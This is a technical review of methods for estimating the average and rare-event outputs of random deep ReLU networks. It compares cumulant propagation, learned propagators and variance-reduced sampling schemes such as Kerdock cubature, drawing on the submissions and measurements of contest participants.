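These estimates are rough, since each constant comes from a single depth and width. But the last row agrees with ARC's finding that K = 4 beats sampling with four hidden layers and does worse with eight. The same constants imply that with four hidden layers, K = 3 should beat sampling by a factor of about 150 and K = 4 by about 14, which is close to what ARC measured. Raising K makes the estimate more accurate in a wide, shallow network, but it also lowers the depth at which sampling becomes the better method.

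### A map of the crossover

In the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, contest participant keenanpepper later asked whether the crossover for K = 2 depends on width, depth or their ratio. Henry, another participant, who posts as jamesrahenry, replied with a grid of direct measurements.

The grid compares covariance propagation, with no fitted constants, to plain Monte Carlo with the same number of FLOPs. Each entry is the squared error of propagation divided by that of sampling, so propagation is more accurate where the entry is below 1. The entries use medians because a few networks have very large errors that would dominate a mean.

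| Hidden layers | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

At width 64, sampling starts to beat propagation somewhere between 16 and 24 layers, while at width 1,024 propagation is still ahead at 48 layers. The two methods are almost exactly tied on the contest's networks, which have width 256 and 32 layers. The 95% interval for that entry runs from 0.75 to 1.38, so it's unclear from the grid which method is ahead there.

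The ratio of errors seems to depend mainly on L²/n. The conjecture predicts this for K = 2, since the error scales as L²/n² and the matching number of samples scales as n. L²/n is 1/4 for 4 layers at width 64, 8 layers at width 256 and 16 layers at width 1,024, and the entries are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12. Deeper networks follow the pattern less closely. L²/n is 4 for both 16 layers at width 64 and 32 layers at width 256, but the entries are 0.64 and 1.04.

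Whether the two methods are equal at the contest's size also depends on how one counts FLOPs. The grid is based on 4n³ FLOPs per layer for propagation, which covers only the two large matrix products, so the sampler gets 2n inputs. ARC counts 7n³ for its own code, which would give the sampler 3.5n inputs and multiply every entry by 1.75. The entry for the contest networks would then be 1.8, and the crossover at width 256 would fall between 16 and 24 layers.

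### Where the error comes from

A single layer's step of covariance propagation can be very accurate even when the final estimate is poor. Henry gave each layer the true means and covariances of its inputs, taken from very large samples, and found an error of 1.16 × 10⁻⁶ after the step at layer 32. When each step instead started from the previous step's estimates, as in normal use, the final error was 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, 52 times as large.

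The single step is accurate in a deep layer because ReLU is nearly linear over a typical neuron's inputs there. trim_qewas (2026) found in *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class* that by the last layer, the mean of a typical neuron's input is more than three standard deviations from zero. About half the neurons are almost always on and half are almost always off. ReLU then passes nearly all of a neuron's inputs or blocks nearly all of them, so the exact shape of the input distribution hardly matters.

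The same change makes errors in the means persist. The next weight matrix doubles their mean square, on average, because each weight has variance 2/n. ReLU then multiplies each neuron's error by the probability that the neuron is on. In an early layer this probability is about one half for most neurons, so ReLU divides the mean square by about four, and the net effect of the layer is to halve it. In a deep layer the probability is almost one for half the neurons and almost zero for the rest, so ReLU only cancels the doubling. By the infinite-width formulas, the net factor per layer for the mean square is about 0.74 after four layers and 0.93 after 32.

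*Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop with a gain of about one, in which errors accumulate undamped. A test in trim_qewas (2026), in *The Compendium*, fits this account. Supplying the true means and covariances after layer 1 didn't improve the contest score, but supplying them after layer 24 improved it by a factor of 3.7. Errors from the early layers, unlike those from the late layers, have time to mostly fade before the output.

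Three contestants also inserted true values at every layer of a running estimator, to find out which part of the estimate was at fault. Henry used plain covariance propagation. trim_qewas used a version with tuned constants. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, used a propagator trained on many random networks. (Keenan Pepper is the keenanpepper of the forum thread.)

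| Estimator | True values inserted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Means | 37 times lower |
| Plain | Variances | 3 times higher |
| Plain | All covariances | 1.7 times higher |
| Tuned | Variances | 8.5 times higher |
| Tuned | All covariances | 1.1 times lower |
| Tuned | Means and covariances | 31 times lower |
| Trained | Means | Almost unchanged |
| Trained | Second moments | 3.3 times lower |
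| Trained | Means and second moments | Over 20 times lower |

Surprisingly, correct variances can make an estimate worse. Henry attributes this to errors in the covariances partly cancelling errors in the means, so correcting only the covariances removes the cancellation. This happened on a small scale in the two-neuron example of covariance propagation, where using the true covariance moved one neuron's estimate further from the truth. Tuning strengthens the effect because the tuned constants balance the errors against each other.

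The plain and trained estimators seem to differ on the means, probably because they store different quantities. Pepper's propagator stores second moments (averages of products) and computes each variance by subtracting the squared mean. In a deep layer, the squared mean makes up most of the second moment, so changing only the means distorts all the variances. Plain covariance propagation avoids this problem because it stores the covariances separately.

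trim_qewas also tested a perfect formula for the step itself and concluded that no better formula could reduce the typical error by more than a factor of 1.19, which is about 1.4 in squared error. This conclusion is too broad. The test corrected only the mean that each step produces and left the errors in the covariances. If every step produced exact means and exact covariances from exact inputs, the final error would be zero, because the starting values are exact.

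The contestants' results for third and fourth cumulants are harder to reconcile. Pepper supplied each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants but left the covariances uncorrected, and the error fell from 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. trim_qewas found almost no gain from true cumulants unless the means and covariances were also exact. Henry found that corrections based on true cumulants raised the error from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. The estimators differ in several ways, and nobody has identified which difference explains the conflicting results. But all three agree that accurate means and covariances together would be enough for a large improvement. Pepper calculates that a propagator with both would beat even quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 4.7 at the same compute.

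### Two repairs that use no samples

Team Puffi's method, SSC, approximates the fourth-order cumulants with little compute. Full K = 4 propagation needs far more compute than the contest allows, while K = 3 leaves out nearly all fourth-order structure. SSC keeps the means, the covariances and a compressed set of third-order cumulants, and after every ReLU it rebuilds the fourth-order cumulants from at most four n-by-n matrices.

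The formula comes from cosmology, where a slow variation across the universe changes the statistics of everything within one survey. Suppose a set of variables is Gaussian with mean zero, but its covariance matrix is itself random and equals C + δB, where δ is a random number with mean 0 and variance s². Averaging over δ gives the fourth-order cumulants

κ(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₖ, hₗ) = s²(BᵢⱼBₖₗ + BᵢₖBⱼₗ + BᵢₗBⱼₖ).

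For a single variable whose variance is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, B is 1 and s² is 0.25, so the fourth cumulant is 0.75. The formula therefore uses one matrix of n² numbers in place of n⁴ cumulants. SSC builds its matrices from the current estimates, and they include the covariance matrix itself and a multiple of the identity. It combines them using a small table of coefficients fitted in advance for each layer. These coefficients need not correspond to any real random covariance, so in a network the formula is only a convenient form for the correction. SSC also uses a small neural network, trained on 160 other random networks, to correct drift in the means.

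On 30 new networks, SSC's error at layer 32 was 77% below that of factorized K = 3 and 48% below that of K = 4. When Cipo switched off only the fourth-order part, the error nearly tripled and rose on all 30 networks, so the improvement doesn't come only from the other fitted corrections. SSC's error grew more slowly with depth, as about L^2.2. At layer 32 it was still 2.9 times that of plain Monte Carlo, though SSC used half of the contest's compute budget and Monte Carlo used all of it.

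Pepper's propagator learns its corrections from data. It carries means, second moments, an n-by-n slice of the third-order cumulants and, for each neuron, 32 more numbers whose meaning is determined by training. Pepper trained all the learned parts together on 499,000 random networks to reduce the error of the final means. The propagator's error in the contest was 1.50 × 10⁻⁵. On a separate test set, switching off the learned parts made the error 4.8 times larger.

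Pepper then found that removing the largest learned component, an attention mechanism for correcting covariances, changed the error by only 0.02%, although it accounted for 61% of the billed compute. Most of the benefit came from small corrections that used very little compute. One of them improves the final means by adding a large, deliberately wrong component to the covariances, which is another case of errors that cancel.

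To compare the methods at 32 layers, one can convert both the accuracy and the compute of each into a number of plain Monte Carlo inputs. A method beats plain sampling if matching its accuracy would take more inputs than the same compute could process. The figures below are approximate and ignore the contest's penalty for running time. They use the output variance of 0.0405 for Pepper's two estimators and Cipo's own sampling runs for the others.

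| Method | As accurate as | Costs as much as |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation, Pepper's version | 690 inputs | 520 inputs |
| Learned propagator, as submitted | 2,700 inputs | 6,100 inputs |
| Learned propagator, without the unused part | 2,700 inputs | 2,100 inputs |
| Factorized K = 3, Team Puffi's code | 5,000 inputs | 24,000 inputs |
| SSC | 22,000 inputs | 32,000 inputs |
| Factorized K = 4, by ARC's FLOP formula | 11,000 inputs | 26 million inputs |

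Both repairs reach an accuracy that covariance propagation can't, but neither clearly beats sampling. The trimmed propagator beats plain Monte Carlo by a factor of about 1.3, and covariance propagation achieves the same margin with a quarter of the compute. Pepper compares the trimmed propagator with quasi-Monte Carlo and finds that it does worse by a factor of 1.35.

The K = 3 figure is uncertain. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* reports an error of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ for ARC's K = 3 method at this size, about seven times Team Puffi's figure. Team Puffi's figure is probably more reliable, because the team checked its code against the predictions of ARC's implementation and describes the check in detail. K = 3 does worse than sampling on either figure.

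### Growing depth and shrinking error

Wu and colleagues leave two cases open even for random networks. One is depth that grows without limit. If depth grows in proportion to width, L/n stays fixed and the conjectured error for a given K doesn't fall as the network grows. The number of inputs that can be sampled with equal compute keeps growing, so sampling eventually wins. The grid already shows this trend. When width is 16 times depth, the ratio of errors rises from 0.11 to 0.21, 0.37 and 0.64 as the network grows from 4 layers at width 64 to 32 layers at width 512. ARC believes that some method without samples can, like sampling, keep its error from growing with depth, but has not found one.

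The theorems also don't cover the other case, a network of fixed width with an error target that keeps shrinking. The only general way to make cumulant propagation more accurate at a fixed width is to raise K, but in deep networks this reduces the error too little to justify the extra compute. At 32 layers and width 256, going from K = 3 to K = 4 roughly halves the error but takes hundreds of times as much compute. In narrow networks, raising K can increase the error, so there may be no K that reaches the target.

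## How well are rare outputs predicted?

A probability is an average, so the methods described so far can estimate it. But the variance-normalized error is a poor measure of accuracy for rare events. An event of small probability p has a variance very close to p. Guessing zero has a squared error of p², so its normalized error is p²/p, or p. For a one-in-a-million event, guessing zero would therefore score as well as an estimate from a million runs, even though it doesn't show how rare the event is. The relative error, which is the typical error divided by p, is a better measure because it is always 100% for a guess of zero.

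### Why sampling usually returns zero

In N independent runs, an event of probability p happens Np times on average, and the relative error of the sampled share is about 1/√(Np). For a probability of one in a million:

| Runs | Chance of at least one hit | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,200% |
| 5,695 | 0.6% | 1,300% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 320% |
| 1 million | 63% | 100% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 32% |
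| 100 million | Over 99.9% | 10% |

With 5,695 runs, the sampler returns zero more than 99% of the time. Otherwise it almost always gets one hit and returns 1/5,695, which is 176 times the true probability p. These occasional overestimates dominate the squared error and make sampling worse than guessing zero until the number of runs N reaches 1/p.

The sampler's error bar also fails when there are no hits, because the textbook formula then gives an interval of zero width around zero. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares this interval with an exact one based on the binomial distribution, which is always valid but wider than necessary. After 5,695 runs without a hit, the exact 95% interval extends from zero to about 0.00065, so the true probability could be one in two thousand or one in a trillion.

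Bai and Lam also show that the width of the textbook interval, relative to the estimate, shrinks as one over the square root of the number of hits. Sampling until there are 30 hits gives a relative error of about 18%, but for a one-in-a-million event this takes around 30 million runs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) defines the problem as the case where collecting enough hits is infeasible, such as a budget of a billion runs and a probability below one in a billion.

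### The test on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested their method on such events using ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output of a neuron in that layer is then the probability that its input exceeds 3.

This threshold produces a wide range of probabilities because the neurons' inputs have different means. The infinite-width formulas give the input to a fourth-layer neuron a standard deviation of about 0.89 over the network's inputs, and a mean that varies between neurons with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the input is roughly Gaussian, the probability that it exceeds the threshold is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ for a mean of 0, 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ for a mean of −1, and about 9 × 10⁻⁹ for a mean of −2.

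Wu and colleagues used 205 random seeds and sorted the results by true probability into seven groups, each covering a factor of ten. Within each group, they divided the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability. They ran factorized cumulant propagation with K = 3 and gave the sampler a comparable number of FLOPs, enough for 5,695 runs. Sampling therefore stops being useful below a probability of about 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

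For outputs with probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. Plain sampling would need about 6 million runs to be this accurate, or roughly 1,100 times the compute. When estimating the average output of networks with four hidden layers, the method's advantage was only 10 to 100 times. For rare outputs, it kept beating every baseline until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. At small enough probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

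ARC is slightly more cautious in its own summary, where it says the method "sometimes" achieves an error below 30%. The test also covers only one width, depth, threshold and value of K.

### Why small errors grow in the tail

Suppose a neuron's input is exactly Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The threshold of 3 is then x = (3 − μ)/σ standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is 1 − Φ(x), the area under the bell curve to the right of x. For large x, this probability shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so a small change in x can change the probability by a large factor.

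Take the neuron with mean −1, for which x is 4.5. If the estimated mean is too high by a tenth of a standard deviation, x becomes 4.4 and the estimated probability rises from 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of 59%. The same error in the mean would matter much less if the threshold were only one standard deviation away:

| Distance x | Gaussian probability | Mean 0.1σ too high | Variance 10% too high | Correction for skewness of 0.05 |
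|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | +16% | +7% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | +38% | +57% | +22% |
| 4.5 | 0.0000034 | +59% | +162% | +75% |

The last column concerns the distribution's skewness, which is the third cumulant divided by σ³. A positive value means a longer right tail. A rough calculation gives a typical skewness of about 0.04 in magnitude in the second layer of a network this wide, so 0.05 is plausible in the fourth. Skewness of this size makes no difference at one standard deviation but a large difference at 4.5.

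Cumulant propagation calculates this correction with the diagram that has three dots in one group, f₃κ(Z, Z, Z)/6. For a step function, f₃ is (x² − 1)φ(x)/σ³, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The corrected probability is therefore

1 − Φ(x) + (skewness/6)(x² − 1)φ(x).

Errors in higher cumulants have effects that grow faster with distance from the mean. Far into the upper tail, at x standard deviations above the mean, an estimated mean that is too high by δ standard deviations multiplies the probability by about e^(δx). If the variance is too high by a fraction v, the factor is about e^(vx²/2). Ignoring a skewness of γ leaves out a factor of about e^(γx³/6), and the fourth cumulant adds an x⁴ term to the exponent. Tracking one more cumulant therefore extends the range over which the estimate is accurate, but an estimate that tracks a fixed number K of cumulants eventually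 fails if the next cumulant isn't zero.

*Skewness correction in tail probability approximations for sums of local statistics* (Fang, Luo and Shao, 2019) describes the same pattern for sums of n independent, identically distributed terms. The relative error of the Gaussian tail vanishes for large n only if x grows more slowly than n^(1/6). Multiplying the tail by e^(γx³/6) raises this limit to n^(1/4). For 256 terms, these powers are about 2.5 and 4, but they are only a rough guide because the theorem doesn't specify the constants. The theorem also doesn't cover a network's neurons, which are correlated and whose sums have a smaller skewness, of order 1/n instead of 1/√n.

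Fang and colleagues also give a simulated example. They counted adjacent pairs of successes in a series of 1,500 trials, each with a one-quarter chance of success, and repeated this a million times. The count has a skewness of about 0.138. These are the errors in its right tail:

| Standard deviations above the mean | True probability compared with the Gaussian formula | Compared with the corrected formula |
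|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% higher | 5% higher |
| 3 | 48% higher | 21% lower |
| 4 | 181% higher | 36% lower |

The correction also improves the left tail, but at four standard deviations the simulated probability is still 86% below the corrected formula's prediction. The simulation produced only one hit in a million repetitions, too few to measure such a rare event accurately.

Wu and colleagues' correction adds a term to the Gaussian probability instead of multiplying it by an exponential, so the result can be negative when the skewness is negative. At a skewness of −0.05, the added term cancels the Gaussian probability once x reaches about 4.9, where that probability is 4 × 10⁻⁷. Beyond that point, a formula with only this correction gives a negative probability. This is one reason to expect the method to break down at very low probabilities, although the K = 3 version also includes some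 fourth-order terms that may delay the breakdown.

### What the other baselines isolate

Wu and colleagues included three baselines besides plain sampling, and these help to show where the advantage comes from.

**Gaussian extrapolation** uses the 5,695 runs to estimate the mean and variance of each input to the step function, then calculates how often a Gaussian with that mean and variance would exceed 3. It works even with no hits, because every run contributes to the estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used a similar method on small language models. Taking the mean and variance from cumulant propagation instead of sampling gave similar results, so most of the error comes from the Gaussian assumption.

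**Cumulant extrapolation** also estimates the third cumulant from the runs and applies the same Hermite formulas as cumulant propagation at the step function. Comparing it with Gaussian extrapolation tests whether third cumulants help, and comparing it with full cumulant propagation tests whether sampling these cumulants is better than calculating them from the weights.

**Zero** is the answer 0 for every neuron. It shows whether a method provides any useful information at all.

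Below a probability of 1/5,695, cumulant propagation did best, followed by cumulant extrapolation, Gaussian extrapolation, zero and finally plain sampling.

The neuron at 4.5 standard deviations shows why this order makes sense. For a nearly Gaussian input, 5,695 runs determine the mean to within about 0.013σ, the variance to within 1.9% and the skewness to within 0.032. As shares of the Gaussian probability, the resulting errors compare as follows:

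| Source of error | Effect on the estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise in the mean | 6% |
| Sampling noise in the variance | 20% |
| Sampling noise in the skewness | 49% |
| Ignoring a skewness of 0.05 | About 75% |
| Plain sampling, counting hits | About 720% |

Gaussian extrapolation is far better than counting hits, and its largest error comes from ignoring the skewness. Estimating the skewness from samples replaces that error with a somewhat smaller one due to sampling noise. Calculating the skewness from the weights avoids this noise, and Wu and colleagues conclude cumulant propagation computes third cumulants more accurately than sampling does.

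That conclusion is plausible, but the two methods also differ in their use of fourth cumulants. At K = 3, cumulant propagation tracks the full trace of the fourth-order cumulants, which lets it estimate each neuron's fourth cumulant. Cumulant extrapolation, as Wu and colleagues describe it, uses only the first three cumulants. A rough calculation like the one for skewness puts the fourth cumulant divided by σ⁴ at about 0.04 in the second layer as well. At 4.5 standard deviations, this would raise the probability by about 60%. Some of cumulant propagation's advantage may therefore come from the fourth cumulants. A sampled baseline with four cumulants would separate the two effects, though sampling noise would be even larger in the fourth.

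None of the baselines is a sampler designed for rare events. Importance sampling is the obvious omission, especially since Hilton reports that it beat methods based on model internals in tests on small language models. The experiment shows that cumulant propagation has a large advantage over plain sampling and simple extrapolation, but not whether it would beat a good importance sampler on the same networks.

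### When a rare event has a separate cause

In this test, the event occurs when one neuron of a random network has an unusually large input. That input is a sum of many small contributions, so the same few low-order cumulants describe both its tail and the rest of its distribution well.

Training could produce a rare event that arises differently. Suppose a neuron's input is a standard Gaussian, but a pattern that appears in the network's input once in a million runs adds 10 to it. The neuron's input then exceeds a threshold of 6 with a probability of about one in a million, almost always because of the pattern. But the pattern raises the mean by only 0.00001 and the variance by 0.0001, and the third and fourth cumulants are 0.001 and 0.01. Even with exact values for all four, the Hermite formula that includes the third- and fourth-cumulant corrections gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, about 650 times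 too low.

An estimator could get this right by tracking the pattern separately and adding its probability to that of the Gaussian tail. It would have to find the pattern in the weights or receive it as advice. The random networks in the test contain no such trained-in pattern, so the test doesn't measure whether a method can find one.

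## How much better than plain sampling can sampling get?

Most comparisons so far are between calculation and plain Monte Carlo. A better sampler still runs the network, but it chooses the inputs so that more of the errors cancel. In networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, the best fixed choice of inputs gives a squared error roughly 2.4 times smaller than independent inputs do. The gain is probably larger in shallower networks, where propagation also does best.

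### Averaging over length exactly

A ReLU network without bias terms scales with its input. Doubling the input doubles every sum, the same sums stay positive, and the output doubles too. For any r ≥ 0,

M(rx) = r M(x).

A Gaussian input X is a random direction U, written as a vector of length 1, multiplied by an independent random length R. Therefore

E[M(X)] = E[R] × E[M(U)].

The average length E[R] of an input vector has a closed formula and is about 15.98 in 256 dimensions. A sampler can give every input vector this length and randomize only its direction.

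The gain is small because the lengths hardly vary. Fixing them removes about 0.002 from the variance of an output whose mean square is 1. At 32 layers the variance is about 0.04, so the reduction should be around 5%. amalgonim (2026), in *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong*, measured 1.4% on 24 networks of that size. Fixing the lengths matters more once other techniques have removed most of the variance due to direction.

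### Opposite pairs

Any function is the sum of an even part, which is the same at x and −x, and an odd part, which changes sign. Antithetic sampling runs the network on both x and −x and averages the results, which cancels the odd part exactly. For a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input z, the average over the pair is |z|/2, which has variance 0.091. The average of two independent outputs has variance 0.170, so pairing reduces the variance by a factor of 1.9.

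However, N runs make only N/2 independent pairs, which doubles the error from the even part. If a share q of the variance is odd, the gain is 1/(2(1 − q)), so pairing helps only when q exceeds one half. The infinite-width formulas give q at any depth. Two opposite inputs have a correlation of −1, and one ReLU layer turns this into 0, so after L layers they are as correlated as two unrelated inputs are after L − 1 layers. The gain is 1.9 with one hidden layer, 1.3 with four, and 1.05 with 32.

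At 32 layers, the measured gain from pairing was 1.007 in amalgonim's test and 1.33 in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) lists another entry with a gain of 1.14. Pairing at least saves some computation, because one multiplication by the first matrix is enough for both inputs, and ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z.

### Whitening the sample

The inputs' covariance matrix is the identity, but a random sample's covariance never matches it exactly. Whitening adjusts the sample so that it does. For example, the one-dimensional sample −2, −1, 1, 2 has a mean square of 2.5, and dividing all four numbers by √2.5 makes it exactly 1.

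In 256 dimensions, take one input from each pair and write these m inputs as the rows of a table X. The adjustment has three steps:

1. Compute G = XᵀX/m, the sample's covariance matrix.
2. Factor G as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal.
3. Replace X with X(Lᵀ)⁻¹, then add the opposites.

The new sample gives the exact average of every quadratic function of the input. The procedure needs at least 256 pairs and takes negligible compute compared with the runs themselves. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* found a gain of 2.1 on top of pairing, and amalgonim put the gain from whitening at 2.00 ± 0.32.

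To find out how much sampling could still improve, amalgonim split the output's variance by degree. A function of direction is a sum of uncorrelated components of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, much like a Hermite expansion. On eight networks of the contest's size, the odd degrees accounted for 56% of the variance, degree 2 for 18%, and the even degrees from 4 upward for 26%. Pairing removes the odd degrees and whitening removes degree 2. The remaining 26% counts double because of the pairing, so the two techniques together can gain at most a factor of 1/(2 × 0.26), or about 1.9. The two gains in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* multiply to 2.8, well above this limit, so at least one of these measurements is probably inaccurate.

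### Spreading the points evenly

*Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means* describes a simple version of quasi-Monte Carlo. It starts from a list g of fixed numbers, the fractional parts of the square roots of prime numbers. The kth point is the fractional part of kg + U, where U is a single random shift. Each coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ turns it into a Gaussian number. The shift makes each point individually uniform, so the estimate is unbiased. Sobol points use binary digits to achieve a similarly even spread.

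A few tens of thousands of points can't fill a 256-dimensional space. They are evenly spread mainly with respect to small groups of coordinates, so they are most accurate for functions that combine a few coordinates at a time. Whitening already handles much of that variation. amalgonim got a gain of 1.73 over independent points from a lattice of evenly spaced points, but when the sample was already white, the factor was 0.97 ± 0.07, which is no measurable gain. Adding opposites to the lattice lowered its gain to 1.46. As amalgonim increased the number of points N, the error fell as N^(−1.01), which is the ordinary Monte Carlo rate, so the even spacing reduced the error only by a constant factor.

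Wu and colleagues found their gains of 1 to 10 using scrambled Sobol points in networks with two to eight hidden layers. At 32 layers, *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results* measured a gain of 1.91 for Sobol points with opposites. The error also depends on how the points are constructed. In one entry that jamesrahenry describes, a lattice based on a generalized golden ratio had twice the error of one based on square roots of primes.

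### The Kerdock rule

The most successful samplers of this kind use a fixed set of directions from the Kerdock code, an error-correcting code, instead of random directions.

An orthonormal basis is a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each dimension. In two dimensions, the coordinate axes form one basis, and rotating them by 45° gives another. Each axis of one basis then makes the same 45° angle with both axes of the other. Together with their opposites, the vectors of the two bases point to the eight corners of a regular octagon.

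In d dimensions, two bases are "mutually unbiased" if every vector of one has an inner product of 1/√d or −1/√d with every vector of the other. Four dimensions have room for three such bases:

- (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)
- ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)
- ½(1, 1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, 1), ½(−1, 1, 1, 1)

Including the opposite of each vector gives a rule with 24 directions. We can test it on the function x₁⁴, whose true average over all directions is 3/(d(d + 2)), or 1/8 for d = 4. The first basis gives 1/4 and the other two give 1/16 each, so the average over the three bases is exactly 1/8. The rule is exact for every polynomial up to degree 5.

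ReLU is not a polynomial, so some error remains. The average of ReLU(x₁) is 0.212, and the rule gives 0.208. For a neuron whose weights point along (1, 1, 0, 0), the rule gives 0.177, which is 17% too low. The error therefore depends on how the bases are oriented relative to the weights.

In 256 dimensions, there is a set of 129 bases made up of the coordinate axes and 128 bases whose entries are all ±1/16. Any two vectors from different bases have an inner product of ±1/16. Including the opposite of each vector, the set has 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, and several other entrants used this same complete set for every network.

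Surprisingly few directions are enough for exactness at degree 4. amalgonim compared the number of adjustable coordinates with the number of conditions to satisfy and estimated that at least 718,229 points were necessary. But a highly symmetric set can need fewer points because it can satisfy many conditions at once. Quadratic functions give a better lower bound. In 256 dimensions, 32,896 of them are independent. If a rule has fewer lines than this (a line is a direction and its opposite), some nonzero quadratic is zero on all of them. The square of that quadratic has a positive true average, but the rule gives zero, so the rule isn't exact at degree 4. The Kerdock rule has 33,024 lines, just above this bound.

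Using only some of the bases takes less compute but loses accuracy. In nygaard's test, 96 bases had 1.8 times the squared error of all 129, and 32 bases had 6 times. The squared error fell roughly as the number of bases to the power −1.2, faster than the −1 of independent sampling.

### Measured ratios

Two groups compared ways of choosing inputs at width 256 and depth 32, with about the same number of runs for each. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, used 50 networks it had already worked with. ely2sh (2026), in *The missing basis was not the mechanism*, used 200 untouched networks and averaged over 16 versions of each rule. Averaging matters because a single network's squared error varied by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4 across ten rotations of the same rule. The table gives squared errors relative to the 128 Kerdock bases without the coordinate axes.

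| Inputs | Team Puffi | ely2sh | Infinite-width prediction by ely2sh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian points | 2.36 | not tested | not given |
| Sobol points with opposites | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Randomly rotated bases with opposites | not tested | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Bases with random signs, with opposites | 1.02 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| 128 Kerdock bases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 129 bases | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

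Team Puffi reports that adding the last basis reduces the error by 19%, while ely2sh reports a reduction of only about 1%. The smaller figure is more believable. A single basis has roughly 128 times the squared error of 128 bases together, so its typical error is about 11 times as large, and its weight in the combined average is 1/129. Adding it would lower the squared error by only about 18% even if its error were exactly opposite to that of the others in every network. Team Puffi's two rules probably also differed in something else, such as their orientation. An unlucky orientation of the team's 128 bases would also explain why bases with random signs did almost as well in its test, although it would make the two Sobol figures agree less closely.

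The gains shrink with depth. For the same number of runs, and with the input length fixed in every case, the infinite-width formulas combined with ely2sh's predictions give these gains over independent directions:

| Hidden layers | Opposite pairs | Sobol points with opposites | 128 Kerdock bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 12 | 37 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 9 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 32 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

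The model underestimates the gains at 32 layers, where Team Puffi measured 2.36 for the Kerdock bases and, by the same table, 1.7 for Sobol points. But it explains why Wu and colleagues saw a range as wide as 1 to 10.

On four-layer networks, a sampler that gains a factor of 9 would remove much of cumulant propagation's 10- to 100-fold lead over plain sampling, at least for budgets near 65,000 runs. The published comparisons don't seem to include the Kerdock rule on networks this shallow.

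### Two proofs that little is left to gain

Both proofs concern the expected squared error over random networks of infinite width. For an equally weighted rule, this error depends only on the inner products ρ between the rule's directions. It equals the average of a function J(ρ) over all pairs of lines, minus a constant that is the same for every rule. J(ρ) is the average of two output correlations, one for inputs with inner product ρ and one for inputs with inner product −ρ.

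ely2sh proved that mutually unbiased bases are the best choice among equally weighted unions of a given number of bases with opposites, at every depth, whenever such bases exist. The argument is short:

1. The power series of the correlation formula has no negative coefficients, so J is a convex function of ρ², meaning that it curves upward.
2. Between any two orthonormal bases, the values of ρ² average exactly 1/d, because each vector has length 1.
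3. The average of a function that curves upward is smallest when all its inputs are equal. Every ρ² must therefore be 1/d, which is the definition of mutually unbiased.

In two dimensions, if one basis is at an angle θ to the other, the values of ρ² are cos²θ and sin²θ. They always average 1/2 and are equal only at 45°. With one hidden layer, the expected squared error at 45° is more than 17 times smaller than when the two bases coincide.

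The theorem also corrects ely2sh's first explanation of the rule's accuracy, which was that the rule is exact up to degree 5. Equal angles between the bases matter much more than exactness. In fact, ely2sh later discovered that the submitted version was not exact, because it lacked the coordinate axes. Adding them gave a measured gain of 0.91%, and the theory predicts 0.93%.

jamesrahenry summarizes a bound that Kellen Heraty, who entered the contest as kaileh57, proved for a much larger class of rules. These rules use any fixed set of at most 66,048 directions with any nonnegative weights. For 32 layers, none of them has an expected error more than 0.0233% below that of the complete Kerdock rule.

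Heraty's proof uses a degree-5 polynomial that matches the correlation function's value and slope at three points. The function's sixth derivative is positive at every depth, so the polynomial lies below the function everywhere else. The polynomial's average over pairs of directions has a known minimum, so the function's average must be at least that large. This last step requires nonnegative weights, because if two directions have weights of opposite sign, replacing the polynomial with the larger function lowers that pair's contribution.

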